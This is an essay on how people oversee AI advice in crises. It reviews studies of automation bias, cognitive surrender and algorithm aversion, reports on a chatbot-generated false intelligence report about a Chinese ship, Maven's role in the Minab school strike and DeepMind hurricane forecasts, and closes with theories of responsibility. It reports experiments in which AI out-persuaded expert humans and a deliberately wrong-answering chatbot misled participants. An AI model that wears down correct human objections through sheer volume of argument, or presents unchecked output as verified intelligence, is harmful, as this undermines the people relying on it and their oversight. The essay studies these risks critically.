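In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, even though half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. The participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, but the result shows that seeing a machine fail does not always make people wary of it.

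People who are supposed to supervise a machine can also fail to step in. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, sometimes with advice from an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, not military officers, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about brief AI courses, which might replace distrust with too much trust.

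*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known overview, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to fall short when it was the AI. One plausible reason is that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at telling when the AI is wrong.

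In the trauma experiment, too, participants did better with AI than without it but worse than the simulated AI. Later trials have also begun to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language-model tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool improved the quality of clinical decisions but made no significant difference to patients' short-term outcomes. This was routine care, in which many patients may recover whatever the clinician decides. In a crisis, better decisions might affect outcomes more, but so might delays in making them.

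### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether.

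The three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

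In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half the AI's answers were wrong.

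The 79.8% figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because the AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. Some who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The acceptance rates also don't show that people had stopped thinking, since some may have considered the explanation and found it convincing.

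The second experiment is more relevant to crises because it gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it did not make people more likely to accept wrong advice. They accepted it 72.3% of the time under time pressure and 74.6% of the time without it. Under time pressure, frequent AI users got 71.3% of puzzles right when the AI was correct and 12.1% right when it was wrong.

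In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a small payment for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted more of the correct advice.

The formula gives a rough way to compare these results with the trauma experiment. The last column shows how often an AI would have to be wrong for these rates of rejection to reduce errors, if both kinds of mistake did equal harm and checking took no time:

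| Who decided | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | AI error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma staff | 51% | 34% | Over 40% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | 20% | 7% | Over 27% |
| Puzzles, 30-second limit | 28% | 33% | Over 54% |
| Puzzles, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | Over 38% |
| Puzzles, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | Over 16% |

The last column favors the people because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. On the other hand, some people counted as rejecting correct advice under the 30-second limit may have run out of time. People might also behave differently with a more accurate AI, so these figures are not forecasts. But even the most careful group would probably have added errors if the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time.

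The experiments used puzzles, which have one answer and need no local knowledge. A duty engineer knows things about her river that the software doesn't, but no participant had that kind of advantage over the AI. The findings may still have significant implications for anyone managing people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) says.

### Arguing with a persuasive machine

An AI system may also talk a reviewer out of a correct objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed in world championships. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

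The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These results make it plausible that a system could wear down an engineer who has only one fact on her side, such as a farmer's phone call, by giving her ten reasons to trust the forecast before she has checked any of them. But the AI in these experiments was used to persuade people, whereas a crisis system may only report its calculations. The experiments also didn't test whether experts would give up a correct judgement about their own work. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies would be an easy precaution, although it might also make useful advice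 less convincing.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. In the robot evacuation, people followed a machine they had just seen fail, but they had to choose an exit at once in a smoky corridor and may have had no plan of their own. Participants in the forecasting experiments had time to compare results.

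In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and the judge can override its recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

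A court could use such records to learn which judges override well, but a crisis organisation usually has too few comparable cases. Still, the better judges' advantage suggests that overrides work best when they draw on information from outside the system, such as the technician's call from the substation.

Experts sometimes have good reasons to reject AI advice. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Critics found that early AI systems for treating sepsis recommended nonsensical actions and undertreated the sickest patients. Doctors have also complained that prediction tools flag irrelevant cases or ones the doctors already know about. Such tools work best on straightforward cases, which experts need the least help with.

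An organisation can't tell from an override rate alone whether its staff are too trusting or too suspicious. It also has to find out which of the rejected outputs were wrong.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In a crisis, people may not have time to find out who is right before they act. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had more faith in experts than Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement. But they agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains regular patterns that can guide a prediction and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is right.

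One person can meet these conditions for some judgements and not for others. The duty engineer may have watched the same gauges on a thousand nights, so her sense that the upstream level looks wrong for a flood deserves attention. Her intuition about how quickly water would reach the campsite deserves much less, because she has perhaps never seen it cross the farmland at night.

To develop sound intuitions about when an AI's forecasts are unreliable, a decision-maker needs to see many forecasts and find out which were wrong. If the system rarely fails, she may learn little about its failures even from long experience, and an update could make what she has learned out of date.

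The training experiment by Moll and colleagues shows the difference between years of service and regular practice. They assigned 35 ambulance staff to either one full day of resuscitation training or an initial session followed by short monthly drills with feedback. A year later, the monthly group scored 4.7 out of 5 for overall performance and the full-day group scored 4.2, even though the monthly group had less professional experience on average. The gap was widest for non-technical skills such as leadership and decision making, at 4.8 against 3.9. The two groups reported similar confidence.

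However, the researchers used the same scenario for the monthly drills and the final test, so the monthly group had practised the situation on which the raters judged it. Such practice is good preparation for a cardiac arrest, where treatment follows a known procedure, but it may help less with a crisis that nobody has rehearsed.

### What has helped people catch errors

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, paying people and giving them immediate feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice they rejected. The experiment combined the two, so it can't show which made the difference. Immediate feedback is hardest to give in a real crisis, when it would matter most, because an engineer may not learn for hours whether opening the gate was right. But an organisation can give it after every case in an exercise.

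Showing the AI's uncertainty has also worked, at least in a routine checking task. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes an experiment in which 30 pharmacists checked whether prescriptions contained the right medication. Half had a "black box" AI that gave only its advice, and half had one that also showed how uncertain it was. The black box AI slowed the first group down, and its bad advice made them less accurate. Showing uncertainty sped up decisions and protected the second group when the AI wrongly approved a medication. As with an escalation trigger, this helps less when the system is confident and wrong.

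The evidence for explanations is weaker. Sivaraman and colleagues report that the effects of explanations on reliance and performance are often mixed and inconsistent across studies. They gave 25 physicians other kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done, as the physicians treated difficult sepsis cases while thinking aloud. Some of this information led the physicians to resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. The study examined how the physicians reasoned, so it doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

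Aviation has long trained people to supervise automation. Pilots learn how each automatic mode works and how it can fail, and they sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills, as The Straits Times column notes. The duty engineer could likewise practise with broken gauges and, on some nights, forecast the river herself.

If every training exercise contained a faulty forecast, the person with the final say might learn to distrust the system. She would then catch a larger share of its errors but also override a larger share of its correct outputs. Trainers would need to mix faulty forecasts with sound ones and score her on both.

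## What has happened in real crises?

Trainers can score an exercise because they planted the fault themselves. In a real crisis, nobody knows beforehand whether the AI is wrong, and the people involved may have reasons not to say afterwards what they saw. Four cases from war, weather forecasting and business still give some idea of who decided what the advice meant, who could have disputed that reading and what information they had.

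### A Chinese ship and its cargo

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were about to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

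Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times, neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific has issued a statement.

The Israeli news site Ynetnews reports that, according to CNN's sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The sources said the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and produced the wrong answer. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying.

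The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. The new format added no evidence about the cargo, but it changed how the finding looked to later readers. Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a screen knows its source and may doubt it, but officers are used to trusting a standard report, probably because they assume a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Commanders treated this report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

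In effect, the chatbot had defined the problem, although nobody had given it that role. Once the cargo was described as "nuclear components", the obvious options were to board the ship, follow it or wait for it in port, all of which assumed the cargo was dangerous. The commanders kept full decision authority, but the report gave them no reason to refuse. The analyst was in a better position to object, having seen both the manifest data and the chatbot's answer.

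Preparations were well advanced by then, and aircraft were already in the air. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources for the move to intercept the ship and two for the detail about an armed boarding party. One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic row, but the United States would have been in the wrong either way.

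The late check worked because officials examined the source material behind the report. Ynetnews does not explain what prompted them. If a rule requires such a check before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late, but if one officer happened to have a doubt, the outcome owed more to luck. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says there is no information on which checks the report had passed before it reached the people planning the operation, or on whether the analyst knew about the error. American officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information.

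The case also doesn't show how common such errors are. One of CNN's sources said it was not the only such case. People outside the military are unlikely to hear about mistakes that nobody noticed, or about the many reports in which a chatbot was right. TechRadar cites the department's figure that more than 1.3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. With that many users, even a very low error rate could produce a lot of false reports.

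Intelligence about Chinese cargo has also been wrong without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was delayed for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The chatbot in 2026 may have made a similar mistake easier to make and harder to spot. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. These are the officials' impressions, but experiments on automation bias make them plausible.

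The report could have told the commanders that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and quoted the manifest lines the chatbot relied on. That would have given them something to question, and an officer who knew about shipping might have seen the error before any aircraft took off.

### The school at Minab

No late check stopped the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war. Counts of the dead differ, partly because some cover only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives 123. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and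 Iranian officials, gives at least 168, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives more than 170.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The site also gained its own entrance, a playground and sports markings. By 2026 the school had a website and posted on social media.

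At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. But the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and commanders never received the note. People reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

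The analyst had the one fact that could have shown the organisation its view of the site was wrong, but had no way to make the organisation act on it. It was as if the farmer beside the bridge had rung the river authority and someone had written his message in a notebook that the duty engineer never opens. The analyst's part in sensemaking ended with the note, because everyone else based their beliefs about the site on the database entry.

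Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners, and it included Anthropic's language model Claude. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by factors such as distance and fuel, and orders the strike. A user who follows these steps chooses how to hit the target, but somebody still has to ask whether it should be a target.

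Reports differ on Maven's role. The New Indian Express, which reconstructs the process from Bloomberg's reporting and other sources, writes that the school site entered the system already classified as military and that Maven helped rank targets. EconoTimes reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the site. Both could be true, since software can recommend a target that people put on a list years earlier.

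The people who then reviewed the proposal included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who plan how to strike a target), lawyers and commanders. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed US Central Command, said people kept the final decision on what to strike and when.

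Having many reviewers does less to prevent an error like this if they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing that a site is a school. If they work from separate evidence, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they share one record, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance may be little better than 30%. Each reviewer at Minab could object, but the record they saw apparently gave them no reason to.

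Civilian-harm staff might have noticed the school. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* explains that these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. They begin by asking who lives, works or studies there, which could have led them to the school's website. But Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the target. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

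The government's first public account of the strike was also wrong. Zee News reports that the Trump administration initially tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. According to Hindustan Times, some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

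### Software or stale records?

The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI. According to Hindustan Times's summary of their account, these staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

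Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true, because Palantir may have supplied what it promised and the military may still have relied on Maven too much. If the company is right about what Maven was for, then staff were counting on a check that did not exist. Neither the software nor its users checked for stale records, and each user could reasonably believe that something else did.

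In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames the people who compile target lists. His sources, who included former military officials, thought the compound had probably been on a list for a long time and that people would have rechecked it 24 to 48 hours before the strike. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

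Albergotti is persuasive about where the error began. The building in Minab was where the database placed it, but its use had changed. Maven's weakness at identifying objects therefore doesn't explain the strike, although Military Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which it was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. An earlier disaster also shows that outdated records can cause such a strike without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch the error still had the embassy at its old address. He also said that an intelligence officer had doubted the target before the strike, but that the officer's concerns did not stop it.

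The argument is weaker as a defence of how the military used AI. Albergotti wrote in March, before Bloomberg described the inquiry's findings, and much of his account concerns what reviewers normally do. An internet search would have helped only if somebody had run it, and people who trust a record rarely look for evidence against it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also warned Albergotti that people could rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

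Maven's earlier record gives little reassurance on this point. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Detecting a vehicle correctly does not establish who is inside it. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the number of strikes it assisted remains secret, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

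### Less than 87 seconds

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of more than one every 87 seconds. That pace doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target, because planners had prepared many targets beforehand and different people can review different targets at the same time.

The New Indian Express reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, which left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. If 20 teams worked 12 hours a day for three days, they could spend about 43 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while five teams could spend about 11. The actual staffing and hours are not public.

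Maven cut the work on target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, according to Zee News. A military can use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to add more targets. Here the order was for an overwhelming assault. The White House counted 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, and the opening day was about three times as busy as that average. Speed may therefore have contributed to the strike, even if the database error came first. But more time might not have saved the school unless someone had used it to look beyond the database.

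After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven, which also helps plan strikes, to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. The tools check for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News.

Whether the tools would have saved the school depends on what data they can search. If they can search only databases connected to Maven, they could miss a note like the one from 2019 for the same reason everyone else did. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. This would add evidence from outside the military's records.

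Investigators reportedly criticised staff for expecting Maven to catch stale intelligence, and its new feature for doing so will encourage the same expectation. The military is meanwhile using the system more widely. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo, reported three weeks after the strike, that gives Maven stable funding as an official programme. Without tests on targets with known errors, nobody will know how much to trust Maven's new checks.

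### Forecasting Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane forecasters had an easier problem and much better information. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was supplying the US National Hurricane Center with live predictions from its experimental cyclone model. The model was trained on decades of weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. For each new storm it generates 50 possible scenarios, up to 15 days ahead. Forecasters saw these alongside predictions from conventional physics-based models, satellite images and measurements from aircraft that fly into the storms.

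On 25 October 2025, Melissa was still a tropical storm in the Caribbean. Philippe Papin, the lead forecaster on duty, predicted that it would become a Category 4 hurricane within 24 hours and begin to turn towards Jamaica. The Guardian reported in November that no forecaster at the National Hurricane Center had ever issued such a bold forecast of rapid strengthening. Papin explained that about 40 of the 50 DeepMind scenarios took Melissa to Category 5, the highest level, but said he was not ready to forecast that himself because the storm's track was still uncertain.

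Melissa reached Category 4 the next day and Category 5 the day after. On 28 October it hit western Jamaica, where it killed dozens of people.

The Center issued the forecast, and Jamaica's authorities issued the warnings for the island. DeepMind's model had a large influence on the forecast, but Papin decided how far to follow it and said publicly where he stopped following it. The Center publishes a written discussion with each full forecast, so other meteorologists could see which evidence the forecaster had used and disagree with it. The commanders who received the report on the Chinese ship had no such explanation. Papin also had evidence that did not come from DeepMind, so if aircraft had found the storm weakening, he would have had good reason to reject all 50 scenarios.

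His caution about Category 5 turned out to be unnecessary, but one storm cannot show that it was a mistake. If 40 scenarios out of 50 correspond to an 80% chance, one storm in five with the same forecast should fall short of Category 5. Someone would have to compare many forecasts like this with what the storms did before concluding that people should defer to the model more often.

The first season's results put pressure on the forecasters to follow DeepMind's model. In a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, which Ars Technica published in November 2025, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. DeepMind's model also did better overall than the Center's official forecasts. If that continues, a forecaster who departs from the model will need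 a good reason each time. But the Atlantic had only 13 named storms that year, and a model that learned from past storms may do worse with an unusual one.

Forecasters can at least find out when to trust it. They issue a new forecast every six hours and learn within days how accurate it was, and the Center publishes its errors every year. Forecasting probably meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for sound intuition (regular patterns and plenty of feedback) better than any other kind of emergency work. An analyst who identifies a ship's cargo, by contrast, may never learn whether the answer was right.

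The model also forecast only a storm's path and strength, which anyone can later measure. Its task did not include deciding which towns to evacuate or how to persuade people to leave their homes. Nobody can say how many lives the better forecast saved, because nobody can rerun Melissa without DeepMind's model.

### Ten Italian firms

Lo Conte and colleagues studied ten large and medium-sized Italian firms, in sectors such as energy, logistics, finance and healthcare, that had used AI tools during disruptions between 2020 and 2024. Over eight months, the researchers interviewed executives, data scientists and crisis managers and read internal documents. At three firms, they also watched simulations or post-crisis reviews and examined logs of how staff had used the AI.

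The researchers developed the idea of critical interpretability from these cases. They treat it as something people and organisations do, not as a property of the software, and divide it into three parts. The AI has to provide material that people can question, such as explanations, the origin of the data and simulations of other scenarios. People have to bring doubt, knowledge of the context and ethical judgement. The organisation has to give them training, a route for raising concerns and permission to use it. Excellent explanations would not help a duty manager whose firm punishes her for doubting the system.

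At two of the firms, staff overrode the AI using facts from outside the system. In a healthcare organisation, emergency staff routinely changed the AI's triage recommendations to account for how many patients were arriving and for ethical concerns. At an energy company, operators noticed that the system underestimated peak demand during surges with political causes, and they took over manually. The operators' case is more convincing because they had identified a particular situation in which the forecasts erred in a known direction, so they did not have to distrust the system in general.

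Staff at two other firms had the opposite problem and trusted the AI's dashboards too much. One firm faced a cyberattack or similar security crisis, and the other faced a logistics crisis. In both, staff stepped in late, and the firms recovered more slowly than they could have. Lo Conte and colleagues found rigid hierarchies or isolated technical teams at these firms. Some staff did not understand how the AI reached its outputs, and others lacked the confidence to question it. Across the study, people also feared being blamed for challenging the system.

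This pattern fits the paper's theory, but a rigid hierarchy could also explain it. Hierarchy can slow a recovery because people wait for permission to act, and it can also discourage them from questioning a dashboard. The delay would then come from the hierarchy, and teaching staff to question AI might not shorten it much. Four firms with contrasting stories are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Even if two firms had good outcomes and two had bad ones purely by chance, the two that overrode the AI would be the ones with good outcomes one time in six.

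The study also has no measured outcomes. Lo Conte and colleagues write that firms where all three parts worked together responded faster and spread fewer errors, but they give no recovery times or error rates. They don't report how many patients did better after staff changed the triage recommendations, or how often an override made things worse. The interviews took place after the crises, when people already knew the results, which makes it easy to call the same behaviour "blind trust" after a slow recovery and "confidence in the system" after a quick one. The researchers also took the firms' comments on the case summaries into account, which can correct mistakes but may soften criticism.

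"You have to know when the AI is wrong," a manager at one of the ten firms told Lo Conte and colleagues. That is good advice, but reviewers in many experiments could not do this. A bank in the study tried to build the skill by training its continuity staff to "challenge the model" in simulated emergencies. Staff worked through how the output would change if the facts were different and looked for ways to make the system fail. The study did not test whether the training worked, and the researchers call for measures that would link this kind of skill to recovery speed and errors.

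At a utility company, the failure began with the data, as at Minab. The AI predicted the wrong flood zones, and the company sent out too few people. The company later discovered that the training data lacked recent terrain data. Anyone questioning the forecast that day would have needed a newer map or a colleague who knew the land had changed.

Three firms in the study, including the healthcare and energy organisations where staff overrode the AI, introduced dual sign-off, which requires both the system and a person to approve any high-impact AI decision. This prevents the software from acting alone, but a manager at the utility who had only the same outdated map would probably have approved the deployment plan. The rule, read literally, could also let the system block a person's decision, and an energy operator who knows that the forecast is too low needs to be able to act without the system's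 approval.

The utility held no single unit accountable for the missed flood zones, and nobody clearly had the job of asking whether the map was still right. Both the engineers and the managers could deny responsibility, since the engineers had not decided how many people to send and the managers had not built the forecast. Lo Conte and colleagues found similar confusion across several firms, where technical teams often "owned" the AI but business units had the authority to make decisions.

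## Who is answerable, and what do the rules require?

The engineers and managers at the Italian utility could each deny responsibility for the missed flood zones, and both groups may have been right. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between suitable alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it will behave, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting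 on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and nobody in the building had told it to ignore the 34th floor.

Matthias rejects requiring an expert to check and take responsibility for every output of software that diagnoses lung cancer in regions without a senior pathologist. If an expert were available to do this, the software would not be needed. The problem is milder for crisis software. The electricity company's duty manager cannot read thousands of alarms in a night, so the company uses software to sort them, but she can still check the few that matter most.

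The gap may also be narrower than Matthias thought. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that whenever a system seems to decide something, people have chosen its objectives, its permissions and where to use it, and that calling the system "autonomous" hides those choices. Nobody foresaw the tree under the bridge, but somebody decided not to put a sensor there, and somebody gave the upstream gauge little weight. Those people can reasonably be expected to explain their choices, even if nobody deserves blame for the flooded campsite.

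Compensation can be easier to arrange than blame, since a law can make a company pay without proof of fault. The European Union's new product liability rules do this for defective software sold from December 2026. As Medsker and Virmani note, the EU has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims that depend on it.

### The moral crumple zone

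In practice, people usually find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for a system failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest the controls absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automated system had information about a crucial water level, but the control room had no direct indicator of it, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Surrounded by alarms, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found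 systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

These operators had the power to override the automation, and they used it when the automation was right. Their instruments had given them a false picture of the situation. An inquiry limited to who switched off the pumps would have missed the problem with the instruments.

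Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and a person in a crumple zone can deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, although the company had designed a job that required one person to spend hours watching for something that almost never happened.

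A responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed, is therefore the opposite failure to a moral crumple zone, in which somebody takes blame that belongs largely to others. A gap can lead to a crumple zone, because an organisation that can't identify who was responsible may blame whoever is named in the approval log.

### Tracking and tracing

Both ideas concern what happens after a failure. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what must be in place beforehand for someone to be fairly held responsible. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons, and argue that a person "in the loop" may have no real control, for instance because she lacks information or just presses a button when a light comes on. They propose two conditions, both necessary.

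They call the first condition tracking. The system, including the people who operate it, must respond to the relevant facts and human moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that told wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so its good record did not show that it was tracking the right thing.

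The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. If the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements.

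On this account, the person in control does not have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, people can control a system through careful work months before a crisis. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because she is in control of it.

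The tracking condition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and whose. The patients, managers and critics of the hospital in the flood's path would give different answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that designers will need to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond to those reasons.

### Two minutes to approve

Suppose the floodgate forecast is late, and the recommendation to open the gate reaches the duty engineer at 1.58 a.m. She has until 2 a.m. to approve it.

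To check the tracking condition, she can ask whether the recommendation would change if a tree had blocked the river. It would not, because the software has no feed from the bridge. She could call the farmer to check, but he may not answer within two minutes, and he would still have to walk to the bridge in the dark. Neither the software nor the engineer, then, would respond to a blockage. If the screen also showed a gauge below the bridge, she could compare the levels in 20 seconds, so the time limit matters less than whether she already has the evidence.

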